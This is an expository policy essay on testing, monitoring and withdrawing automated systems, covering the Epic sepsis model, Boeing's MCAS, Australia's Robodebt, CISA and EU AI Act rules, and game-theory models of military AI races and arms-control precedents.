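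The log has to include the objects that the software correctly ignored. Without them, nobody could tell how many harmless objects had passed or apply the base's stop condition of two errors in 300. It takes 15 days for 300 objects to pass, so a system that overwrites its log every week would hold fewer than half of them. The supplier of a military system often cannot see the log, so the contract should name an independent inspector with the necessary security clearance.

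The notice period should be at least as long as the trial. At the base, 30 days' notice is enough for the 15-day trial of 99% reliability, but not for the 150-day trial of 99.9%. The buyer must also be able to keep the old version, with support, during the trial, or it may have to choose between an untested gun and one that nobody will repair.

The right to suspend use should cost the buyer nothing. If the base has to pay $50,000 a month for automatic mode even when it is off, a three-month suspension wastes $150,000 that somebody will have to justify. The contract should also limit the supplier's own right to stop. It could let the supplier decline to provide the next version, with six months' notice, but forbid it to disable the one in use. That would address the Pentagon's fear of losing a model in the middle of an operation, and the supplier could still refuse further business. The base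 also has to keep its crew practised in approval mode, because a commander will hesitate to switch off the automatic gun if the operators have forgotten how to work without it.

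## Regretted deployments in health care, aviation and public administration

Civil buyers need the right to test a product and switch it off as much as military buyers do. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis-prediction program before outsiders had measured how well it worked. Boeing let a flight-control function act on a single sensor's reading, and the Australian government sent people automated debt notices without legal authority.

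### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score and recalculates it every 15 minutes. A hospital can have the software alert staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

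Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This figure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals and found a figure of 0.63. The results at a threshold of 6 were as follows.

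| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. It also added little to what doctors already knew, because only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged, or one for every 38 alerts, had gone without timely antibiotics. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check an alert, finding one such patient takes more than six hours. That time might be justified if it saves a life, but a hospital would have to weigh it against the nurses' other work.

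The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between the figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as an input, so it could give high scores to patients whom a doctor had already begun to treat, too late for an early warning. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

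*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside checks of Epic's original sepsis model have produced areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83. The model might therefore perform as Epic advertised at one hospital and slightly worse than chance at another. A hospital could find out only by testing the model on its own patients, and many hospitals adopt such tools without doing so.

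Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and hospitals can adapt it using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 stays in four health systems, all of which had used the original for alerts and then replaced it. In each system, they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

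| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients excluded for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the original at every site. With the original, only 7% to 14% of flagged patients had sepsis at the same 60% threshold. But a hospital still can't copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases. MetroHealth had the best area under the curve, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was rarer among its patients.

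The last row of the table qualifies the 60%. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases. Wong and colleagues also warn that the alerts may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics used to define a case, which would make the model look more accurate. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

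The original model counts as a regretted deployment at the hospitals that replaced it, because the test for regret is withdrawal, compensation or an official finding. But in August 2025 Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version. Some models are also still evaluated late. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a program for children that two emergency departments were already using.

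### Boeing's MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they could push its nose up. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

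As the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, explains in its summary of the case, one bad reading could make the aircraft uncontrollable:

1. A faulty sensor reports that the angle of attack is too high.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser by a fixed amount, which lowers the nose.
3. The pilot presses a switch to move the stabiliser back, then releases it.
4. Releasing the switch resets MCAS. If the sensor still reads high, MCAS lowers the nose again five seconds later.
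5. The movements add up until the pilots can no longer raise the nose by pulling on the controls.

The alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, neither crashed aircraft had a cockpit warning of sensor failure, and Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots about MCAS.

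On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A workshop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's sensors during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed. On 7 November the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself, and it told Boeing to work on the software. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

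Between the crashes, the FAA relied on pilots to recognise the fault and correct it in time. Boeing had made a similar assumption when it designed MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists faulty assumptions about pilots' response times among the causes. It also describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took about 10 seconds to respond to a false activation, with a "catastrophic" result. Boeing could have tested the assumption more fully by giving a false reading to crews who had never heard of MCAS.

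The FAA had an argument for waiting after the first crash, because the investigation was incomplete and a plausible interim remedy was available. It linked the two accidents only when it had satellite data and wreckage from the second. But when it later set conditions for the aircraft's return, it required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew followed a procedure. By that standard, a new procedure alone was not enough in November 2018.

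Boeing's changes dealt with the separate weaknesses one by one.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors |
| MCAS acted again after each correction | It acts once, and cannot act again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Repeated movements overwhelmed the pilots | A limit leaves pilots enough control to fly the aircraft |
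| The disagreement alert did not work on every aircraft | It is standard on all of them |
| A miscalibrated sensor passed its repair | The repair ends with an independent check |

The flight computers also gained a monitor that shuts down wrong stabiliser commands, and pilots received new procedures and training. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its review before letting the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

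A second sensor or classifier helps little if it fails for the same reason as the first. If a workshop miscalibrates both sensors in the same way, comparing them loses most of its benefit, so checking them after repair is as important as the software.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the regulations. The House committee accepted that the aircraft complied and concluded that the regulatory system was at fault. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee also blamed commercial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which led Boeing to cut costs and protect its production schedule.

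### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, traced it to a 2015 budget measure. The government piloted the scheme, then expanded it in later budgets.

The scheme relied on income averaging. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only a total for the year, which the software spread evenly across fortnights. A woman who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, would correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging would give her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. The government then expected people like her to disprove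 the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year. Many people on benefits have uneven earnings, because they claim when they lose work or can find only irregular shifts. In a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

The scheme also had no lawful basis. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* (Schneider, 2023) reports Holmes's finding that people knew from the scheme's inception that it was inconsistent with social security law. The inquiry heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about its legality (The New Daily, 2023). The government therefore had legal advice as a check on the scheme, but the check failed because nobody with the power to stop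 the scheme acted on the advice.

A trial run could easily have missed the problem, because if managers judge a debt-recovery scheme by the money it claims, they count every false debt as a success until someone proves it false.

The scheme ended in November 2019, the month the Federal Court ruled against it. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business (2023) reports. It had collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, which included refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

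The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes an official statement that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The statement came from a government whose political opponents had run the scheme, and its figure of more than 500,000 victims is higher than the number of people with debts. The court's ruling and the refunds do not depend on which figure is right.

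### Fixed rules and learned models

MCAS and Robodebt were automated systems, but neither used machine learning. MCAS followed rules that engineers had written, and Robodebt's central step was a division calculation. So neither case is evidence of how often learned models make mistakes.

People could also have found the faults in MCAS and income averaging without large trials. An engineer who read the rules for MCAS could have seen that one faulty sensor reading would activate it, and anyone who worked through one irregular income could have seen that averaging gave the wrong result. Inspecting a learned model is seldom enough to find its faults. Epic's original model was a fairly simple regression, but Michigan still needed thousands of records to find out how accurate it was on Michigan's patients, because even a full list of its weights would not have shown this.

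Repairs to a learned model are also harder to check. Boeing could add a rule that MCAS acts only once and then check that it did, whereas a retrained model needs a new trial. The buyer can still put a fixed limit around a learned model, as Boeing did when it limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, because the limit applies whatever the model recommends.

A neural network and a division sum require the same decisions about authority and supervision: how much the system may do based on one input, whether a person can correct it in time, and who must respond to a warning. With either, one mistake can affect hundreds of thousands of people before a court stops it, far more than a clerk who misunderstood the law would harm.

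### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Three famous cases may be unusual, but *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) includes many more. It covers government software that helps officials make decisions or replaces them, for example in detecting fraud or judging whether child-protection services should act. According to Carnegie UK (2022), which published the study, it identified 61 occasions when governments in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe cancelled or paused such projects.

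The University of Southampton's *Governments' use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice* reports that some projects, including facial recognition in Canada and the United States, ended when a controversy became public. Others end because of legal action or the threat of it. In 2020, after campaigners began a legal challenge, the British Home Office dropped an algorithm that sorted visa applications. These pressures come from outside, which suggests that owners do not always act on their own monitoring.

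Researchers can include a cancellation only if it left a public trace, such as a press report, a court record or an official review. They will probably miss a disappointing program that an agency quietly switches off. Controversial systems are therefore likely to be over-represented, and so are countries with an active press and good access to official records.

The 61 cases can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many such systems governments were using. They would be about 10% of 600 systems, but about 1% of 6,000. Even a complete list would not be enough, because harmful systems can stay in service, and cancelling a project after a bad trial, before it affects anybody, is a good decision.

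The collection is more useful as a list of warnings. An official who plans to automate fraud detection can look up earlier attempts and ask which objections ended them and whether the new system would face the same ones.

### Why owners delay withdrawal

A stop condition sets out when an owner should switch a system off, but by then the owner may no longer be able to manage without it. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published guidance for infrastructure operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and that operators may miss safety information that the AI has missed. The remedy is regular practice without the system, which takes up staff time that the AI was supposed to save.

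Dependence on a system can also prevent its owner from finding out whether withdrawing it would do harm. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both Epic models at the same time without either one alerting staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial would have been easy before deployment. An owner who expects this difficulty can introduce a system in some wards first and keep the others as a comparison.

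Replacing a system takes work even when a better one exists. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original model almost three years after Epic released an improved second version. Their reasons are not public. Some may lack the staff to adapt and test the new version, and others may be among the hospitals where the original works reasonably well.

Money already spent should not affect the decision to end a deployment, but expected savings often do. Robodebt was a budget measure, so cancelling it would have left the government with less revenue than planned and raised the question of refunds. The scheme raised an average of about A$32 million in unlawful debts a month, so delaying cancellation for fear of refunds would have increased the amount to be refunded.

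A system is easier to withdraw when the people deciding don't lose by withdrawing it. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX against the interests of Boeing and the airlines, although the House committee thought the agency had been too close to Boeing. Few hospitals or welfare offices answer to a body with similar power over their software.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

CISA wrote its voluntary guidance on operational technology with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes such as water treatment and power generation.

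It starts from a position close to the principle that capability does not justify deployment. Before adopting AI, an operator should ask whether it is the most suitable technology for the need, and whether an established one would do. The comparison should cover security, cost, complexity, the effect on safety, and whether the organisation can maintain the system. The operator should consider how to install the system safely only after making this comparison.

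CISA and its partners advise particular caution with large language models, which can produce plausible but false answers and, in their view, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. They see more use for smaller predictive models that detect equipment faults, and for language models in business tasks away from the controls. Where AI directly influences the controls, they want operators to limit what it can do without a person, because a problem can grow before anybody notices.

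Other recommendations closely match the weaknesses of MCAS. Operators should check AI output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses. They should decide in advance what level of performance will make them return the plant to ordinary automation or manual control. Testing should start on separate equipment and move to the working plant only after enough success. Suppliers should disclose where a product contains AI, and operators should control when the AI features are on.

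The guidance gives the example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. To justify its use, the model should reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, with few false alarms. These are good targets because the model could fail to meet them. But the only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example omits the more serious risk that the model misses a failure that staff have stopped looking for.

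Meeting the requirement for few false alarms also takes a very low error rate, because failures, like hostile drones at the air base, are rare. If a plant has 20 generators that each fail once in five years, and a model checks every one daily, a 1% error rate produces about 73 false alarms a year, compared with four real failures. CISA and its partners recommend making this comparison.

### The EU's high-risk duties

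The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it mostly governs how organisations supply and use AI in infrastructure and leaves them to decide whether they need it. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits or prioritise emergency patients.

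Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, document the design, and build in logging and human oversight. Organisations that use the systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to supervise, keep the logs, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force that July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need safety approval under certain other EU laws. The Act generally exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design is later changed significantly, though public authorities' systems must eventually comply. Operators may therefore avoid the duties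 by installing a system before the deadline.

The Act also leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A European copy of Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside it, even though assessing benefits is on the high-risk list. Other laws would still apply, as social security law did in Australia. The CISA guidance is broader, because operators can also apply it to conventional automation.

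### An order of checks for an operator

An operator can start with the checks that take the least work and are most likely to settle the decision. A waterworks, for example, might consider using a learned model to set its chlorine dose. A conventional controller already does this, and the supplier promises that the model would use 10% less chlorine.

| Check | Question | Answer that should stop the project, at least for now |
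|---|---|---|
| Need | Would the present controller save nearly as much if engineers adjusted it properly? | Yes |
| Legal authority | Do the rules allow a learned model to set the dose, and who will sign for it? | No, or nobody will sign |
| Wrong inputs | What happens if the chlorine sensor reads zero? | The dose can rise above a safe limit |
| Silent local trial | Over a full year, how do the model's doses compare with the present controller's, while the model controls nothing? | They are worse in any season, or staff cannot keep up with the alarms |
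| Staff | Can operators who do not expect a fault notice and correct it? | Safety depends on a fast reaction |
| Way back | Can the plant return to the old controller within an hour, and have staff practised it recently? | No |

The waterworks can answer the first two questions in days, without any data from the supplier. A year's trial would be wasted if the plant does not need the system or cannot lawfully use it. The test with a wrong input takes perhaps an afternoon on separate equipment. If the system fails, engineers can add a fixed upper limit on the dose, outside the model, and repeat the test before the long trial begins.

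The trial needs to last a year because water changes with the seasons, and a model that does well in winter may not do well after summer storms. During the trial, the plant loses only the promised savings, which are A$5,000 if it spends A$50,000 a year on chlorine. That is very little compared with the harm from one wrong dose to a town.

After updating the model, the waterworks should repeat the wrong-input test, and run another silent trial if the change is large. After a serious failure, it should switch back to the old controller before investigating. It can do this easily only if it has kept that controller in working order.

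## When a rival may field the system first

A defence ministry may have a rival working on the same weapon, and each month the ministry spends on testing gives that rival another month to field it first. A waterworks has no such rival, so it can spend a year on a silent trial.

### The argument for speed

In its AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth, who signed it, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.

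The argument for speed is serious. Waiting carries its own risk, because a rival's progress can do harm even if a ministry does nothing. Forces learn things from using a system that they could not learn on a test range, and those who start earlier can correct their mistakes earlier. Commercial models also improve so fast that a model is outdated by the end of a long approval process. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that Microsoft took 18 months to bring a version of ChatGPT to the government's secure cloud, whereas Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. No complex system is perfectly aligned, so a ministry that waited for perfect alignment would never field one.

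But Hegseth compares the risks of delay and errors without estimating either. Delay may well do more harm than errors when software drafts supply orders, but the opposite may be true for a gun that could shoot down a hospital helicopter. His memorandum applies one ranking to both, because it covers everything from office work to "kill chain execution". He also asked for regular figures on how fast units deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects their missions, but the unclassified text includes no measure of accidents or wrong targets.

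Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Slow testing can be an operational risk, but so can skipping a test. Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, set a stricter standard. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, military AI must be reliable, cope with conditions its makers did not expect, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable. Officials who apply that standard will sometimes have to refuse a system even if it is delivered on time.

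### What to find out about the rival

Suppose intelligence officers warn that a neighbouring state is about to field swarms of drones that choose their own targets. The imaginary base is within the drones' range, and the ministry proposes to buy swarms too.

The ministry should first ask whether the neighbour has a working system, because a rival's demonstration proves no more than a supplier's. North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo in November, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, but that is weak evidence that crews can use the weapon. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful of Soviet launchers, and by then the United States was building many more of its own. If a rival fielded its system without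 testing it, the system may also fire on the rival's own aircraft.

If the threat is real, the ministry should ask whether matching it would help. Owning a swarm would not in itself stop the neighbour's drones from reaching the base. It might deter the neighbour or destroy the launch sites, but the ministry would need an explanation of how. Matching is easier to justify when the two weapons would fight each other directly, as when one side's interceptors are too slow to catch the other's drones.

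A defence might do more good than a matching weapon. Jammers, nets, extra operators or the automatic gun would protect the base even if the intelligence was wrong about how the drones choose their targets. A defence also tends to give the neighbour less reason to hurry. A gun beside one airfield does not make the neighbour fear a first strike, but some larger defences can. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because each feared that the other might feel safe enough behind them to strike first.

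### A game with two states

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can clarify when fear of a rival justifies fielding an autonomous weapon. Suppose that states A and B each decide whether to field the same one, without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below measure how good each result is for each state, and *c* is the harm a state should expect from its own weapon's mistakes.

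| | B holds back | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 − *c* for B |
| A fields | 4 − *c* for A, 0 for B | 2 − *c* for each |

Let *q* be the probability that B holds back. If A holds back, its expected payoff is 3*q*. If A fields the system, its expected payoff is 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) − *c* = 2 + 2*q* − *c*. Holding back is therefore better for A when *q* is greater than 2 − *c*.

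| Accident cost *c* | A's expected result from fielding | A's expected result from holding back | When holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 2*q* | 3*q* | Never |
| 1.5 | 0.5 + 2*q* | 3*q* | If B is more than 50% likely to hold back |
| 2.5 | 2*q* − 0.5 | 3*q* | Always |

With no accident cost, both states field the system and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At an accident cost of 1.5, there are two stable results. If both hold back, each gets 3, and a state that fielded the system alone would get only 2.5. If both field it, each gets 0.5, and a state that held back alone would get 0. Each state's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so a believable promise or a way of checking is very useful.

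In this game, Hegseth's claim is correct whenever *c* is less than 2 − *q*. If B is certain to field, that limit is 2. A weapon with *c* above 2 is a bad choice for A however reckless B may be, because its accidents would harm A more than going without it would.

The two states may weigh accidents differently. Suppose B cares little about accidents and subtracts only 0.5 from its payoff for them, while A subtracts 1.5. B will then field the system whether or not A does. A gets 0.5 if it fields the system too and 0 if it doesn't, so a careful state may reasonably follow a careless one.

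Making the weapon safer can leave both states worse off. If engineers cut accident losses from 2.5 to 0.5, both states switch from holding back, with a payoff of 3 each, to fielding the weapon, with a payoff of 1.5 each. States still have reason to test, because each would want the safer weapon if the other fielded one. But the example suggests that states can agree on limits most easily while a weapon is still unreliable and neither side much wants to use it.

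### What the game leaves out

The 50% threshold depends on the invented numbers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table for the race to build human-level AI and warns readers to trust the order of the results, not their size. If facing the weapon without having it were worth −2 rather than 0, A would need to be more than 83% sure that B would show restraint, at an accident cost of 1.5.

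The game also assumes that A's choice does not affect B's. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, and this can reverse the game's result. In the original game, with an accident cost of 0.5, fielding is better for A whatever B does. Now suppose B can see A's preparations, and is 80% likely to hold back if A does but 20% likely if A prepares to field. Holding back is then worth 2.4 to A, and fielding is worth 1.9.

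Real rivals also meet more than once. Suppose they play the game every year, accidents cause no losses, and each would respond to a breach by fielding the system permanently. A state that fields first gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Restraint is then the better choice if, after each year, the chance of another is more than 50%. But this works only if each side can see what the other has done, because a state that cheats in secret keeps getting 4.

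A could also finish the weapon, test it and keep it in store, ready for use within weeks. Suppose that this reserve raised A's result from 0 to 1.5 when B fields first. If the loss from accidents were 1, any chance that B would field would then make holding back better for A, whereas without the reserve it would make fielding better. The reserve would cost money, and B might take it as a sign that A was about to field.

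The table omits civilians near the fighting unless a state counts their deaths as a loss. With more than two states, the chance that at least one misjudges the weapon and fields it also rises, which is another instance of the unilateralist's curse.

### When an accident would hit everyone

The two-state game assumes that each state bears the harm from its own accidents. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of competition between AI developers, makes the same assumption. This assumption fits the gun at the air base, whose errors would mostly harm its owner's side, but not a weapon whose error could start a war.

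*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's system causes a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0.

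Suppose two teams know each other's capability. Let *d* be the leader's advantage in capability and *s* the level of safety it chooses. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* measures the enmity between them. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1.

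| Lead *d* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the racing model, a team that is well ahead has room to be careful, and a close race between enemies is the most dangerous kind. Hegseth claims in his memorandum that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI. If he is right, the model gives the Pentagon a reason to use part of that lead for testing.

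Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can create more danger when they know more about each other's capability, because teams that learn they are nearly level cut safety the most. In the two-state game, however, A benefits from knowing that B is holding back. A state might therefore want to let inspectors confirm that it has not fielded a weapon without revealing how close it is to having one.

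*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a newer model of the race to human-level AI, is bleaker. It finds that when the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster would hit everyone, the players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the risk is. The two-state game helps explain why. If both states lose *D* when either one fields the system, and B is certain to field it, then A loses *D* whatever it does, so the disaster no longer affects A's choice.

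But if B might hold back, A's restraint could prevent the disaster. Holding back is then better for A when *q* is greater than 2/(1 + *D*), which means a chance of B's restraint above 20% if *D* is 9, or above 10% if *D* is 19. A large shared danger can therefore still deter both states, but only if neither is certain that the other will go ahead.

### Renouncing biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks and kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

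In the game, this would be the worst result for the United States, which held back while its rival went ahead. Yet American governments have not tried to reverse the decision. The United States would have gained little by matching the Soviet Union. It had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and its military doubted the value of weapons that act slowly and drift with the wind. Nixon's advisers also worried that the American programme was showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

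The accidents happened on the Soviet side. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

Restraint might have been a worse choice for a country without another deterrent. Restraint also did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty included no inspections that could have corrected this belief.

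### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies had developed such weapons but not yet used them widely, and China had begun to market a portable one. The United States cancelled a similar project. China and the United States later joined the ban, and no army is known to have used these weapons on a large scale since.

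The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because states gave up a weapon that already worked, but they gave up very little. The ban permits lasers that measure distance, guide bombs, disable sensors or dazzle people temporarily, and armies have many other ways to stop enemy soldiers. In the game, being the only side to field such a weapon would be worth hardly more than mutual restraint.

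Autonomy is useful in far more tasks than blinding lasers are, so a ban on all autonomous weapons would require the states that have them to give up much more. The laser ban is a better model for narrow bans like the one proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. The gun at the base might then remain legal if its owner could predict what it would fire at.

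### Leaving the landmine treaty

Some states have come to regret giving up a weapon. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or steps on them. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and laid mines there on a huge scale, its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

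The withdrawing states argued that they had to defend long borders against a much larger army that the mine ban treaty did not bind. Finland had joined the treaty in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines, which it would now have to replace. Opponents of the withdrawals reply that civilians are the large majority of recorded mine casualties, and that mines keep killing for decades after a war.

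As with a regretted deployment, it is fair to judge the governments' decision by what they knew at the time. They knew when they joined that Russia had stayed out. Many of them thought a large war in Europe was unlikely and that other weapons could do the same job. The first assumption turned out to be wrong, and governments still disagree about the second.

The treaty also restricts withdrawal. A state must wait six months, and if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. This wartime rule has a purpose, since a promise that lapses as soon as fighting starts protects few people. Russia's neighbours could leave because they were at peace. Ukraine, already at war, declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. A government that promises not to field a weapon should therefore decide in advance what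 would make it reconsider, much as a commander sets stop conditions for a system in use.

### Why restraint in software is hard to check

Inspectors can at least count mines and missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they solved a difficult case under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can examine parts of a neural network, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

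At the air base, a foreign inspector could count the guns but could not see from outside whether the owner had locked automatic mode. Even if the inspector examined the software, the owner could install another version the next day. A steel stop that limits where the gun can point is easier to inspect, as are limits on how many launchers a state has or where it puts them. Agreements about what inspectors can see may therefore last longer than agreements about software.

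Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. They suggest that formal limits may be premature and that states could begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other about their research. These measures would not stop a state determined to cheat, but they could make each side think it more likely that the other is holding back. That belief matters most when the harm from accidents is in the middle range.

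### The Geneva talks

Many governments wanted something stronger than voluntary openness. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to the Straits Times, the five that voted against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China was among nine that abstained.

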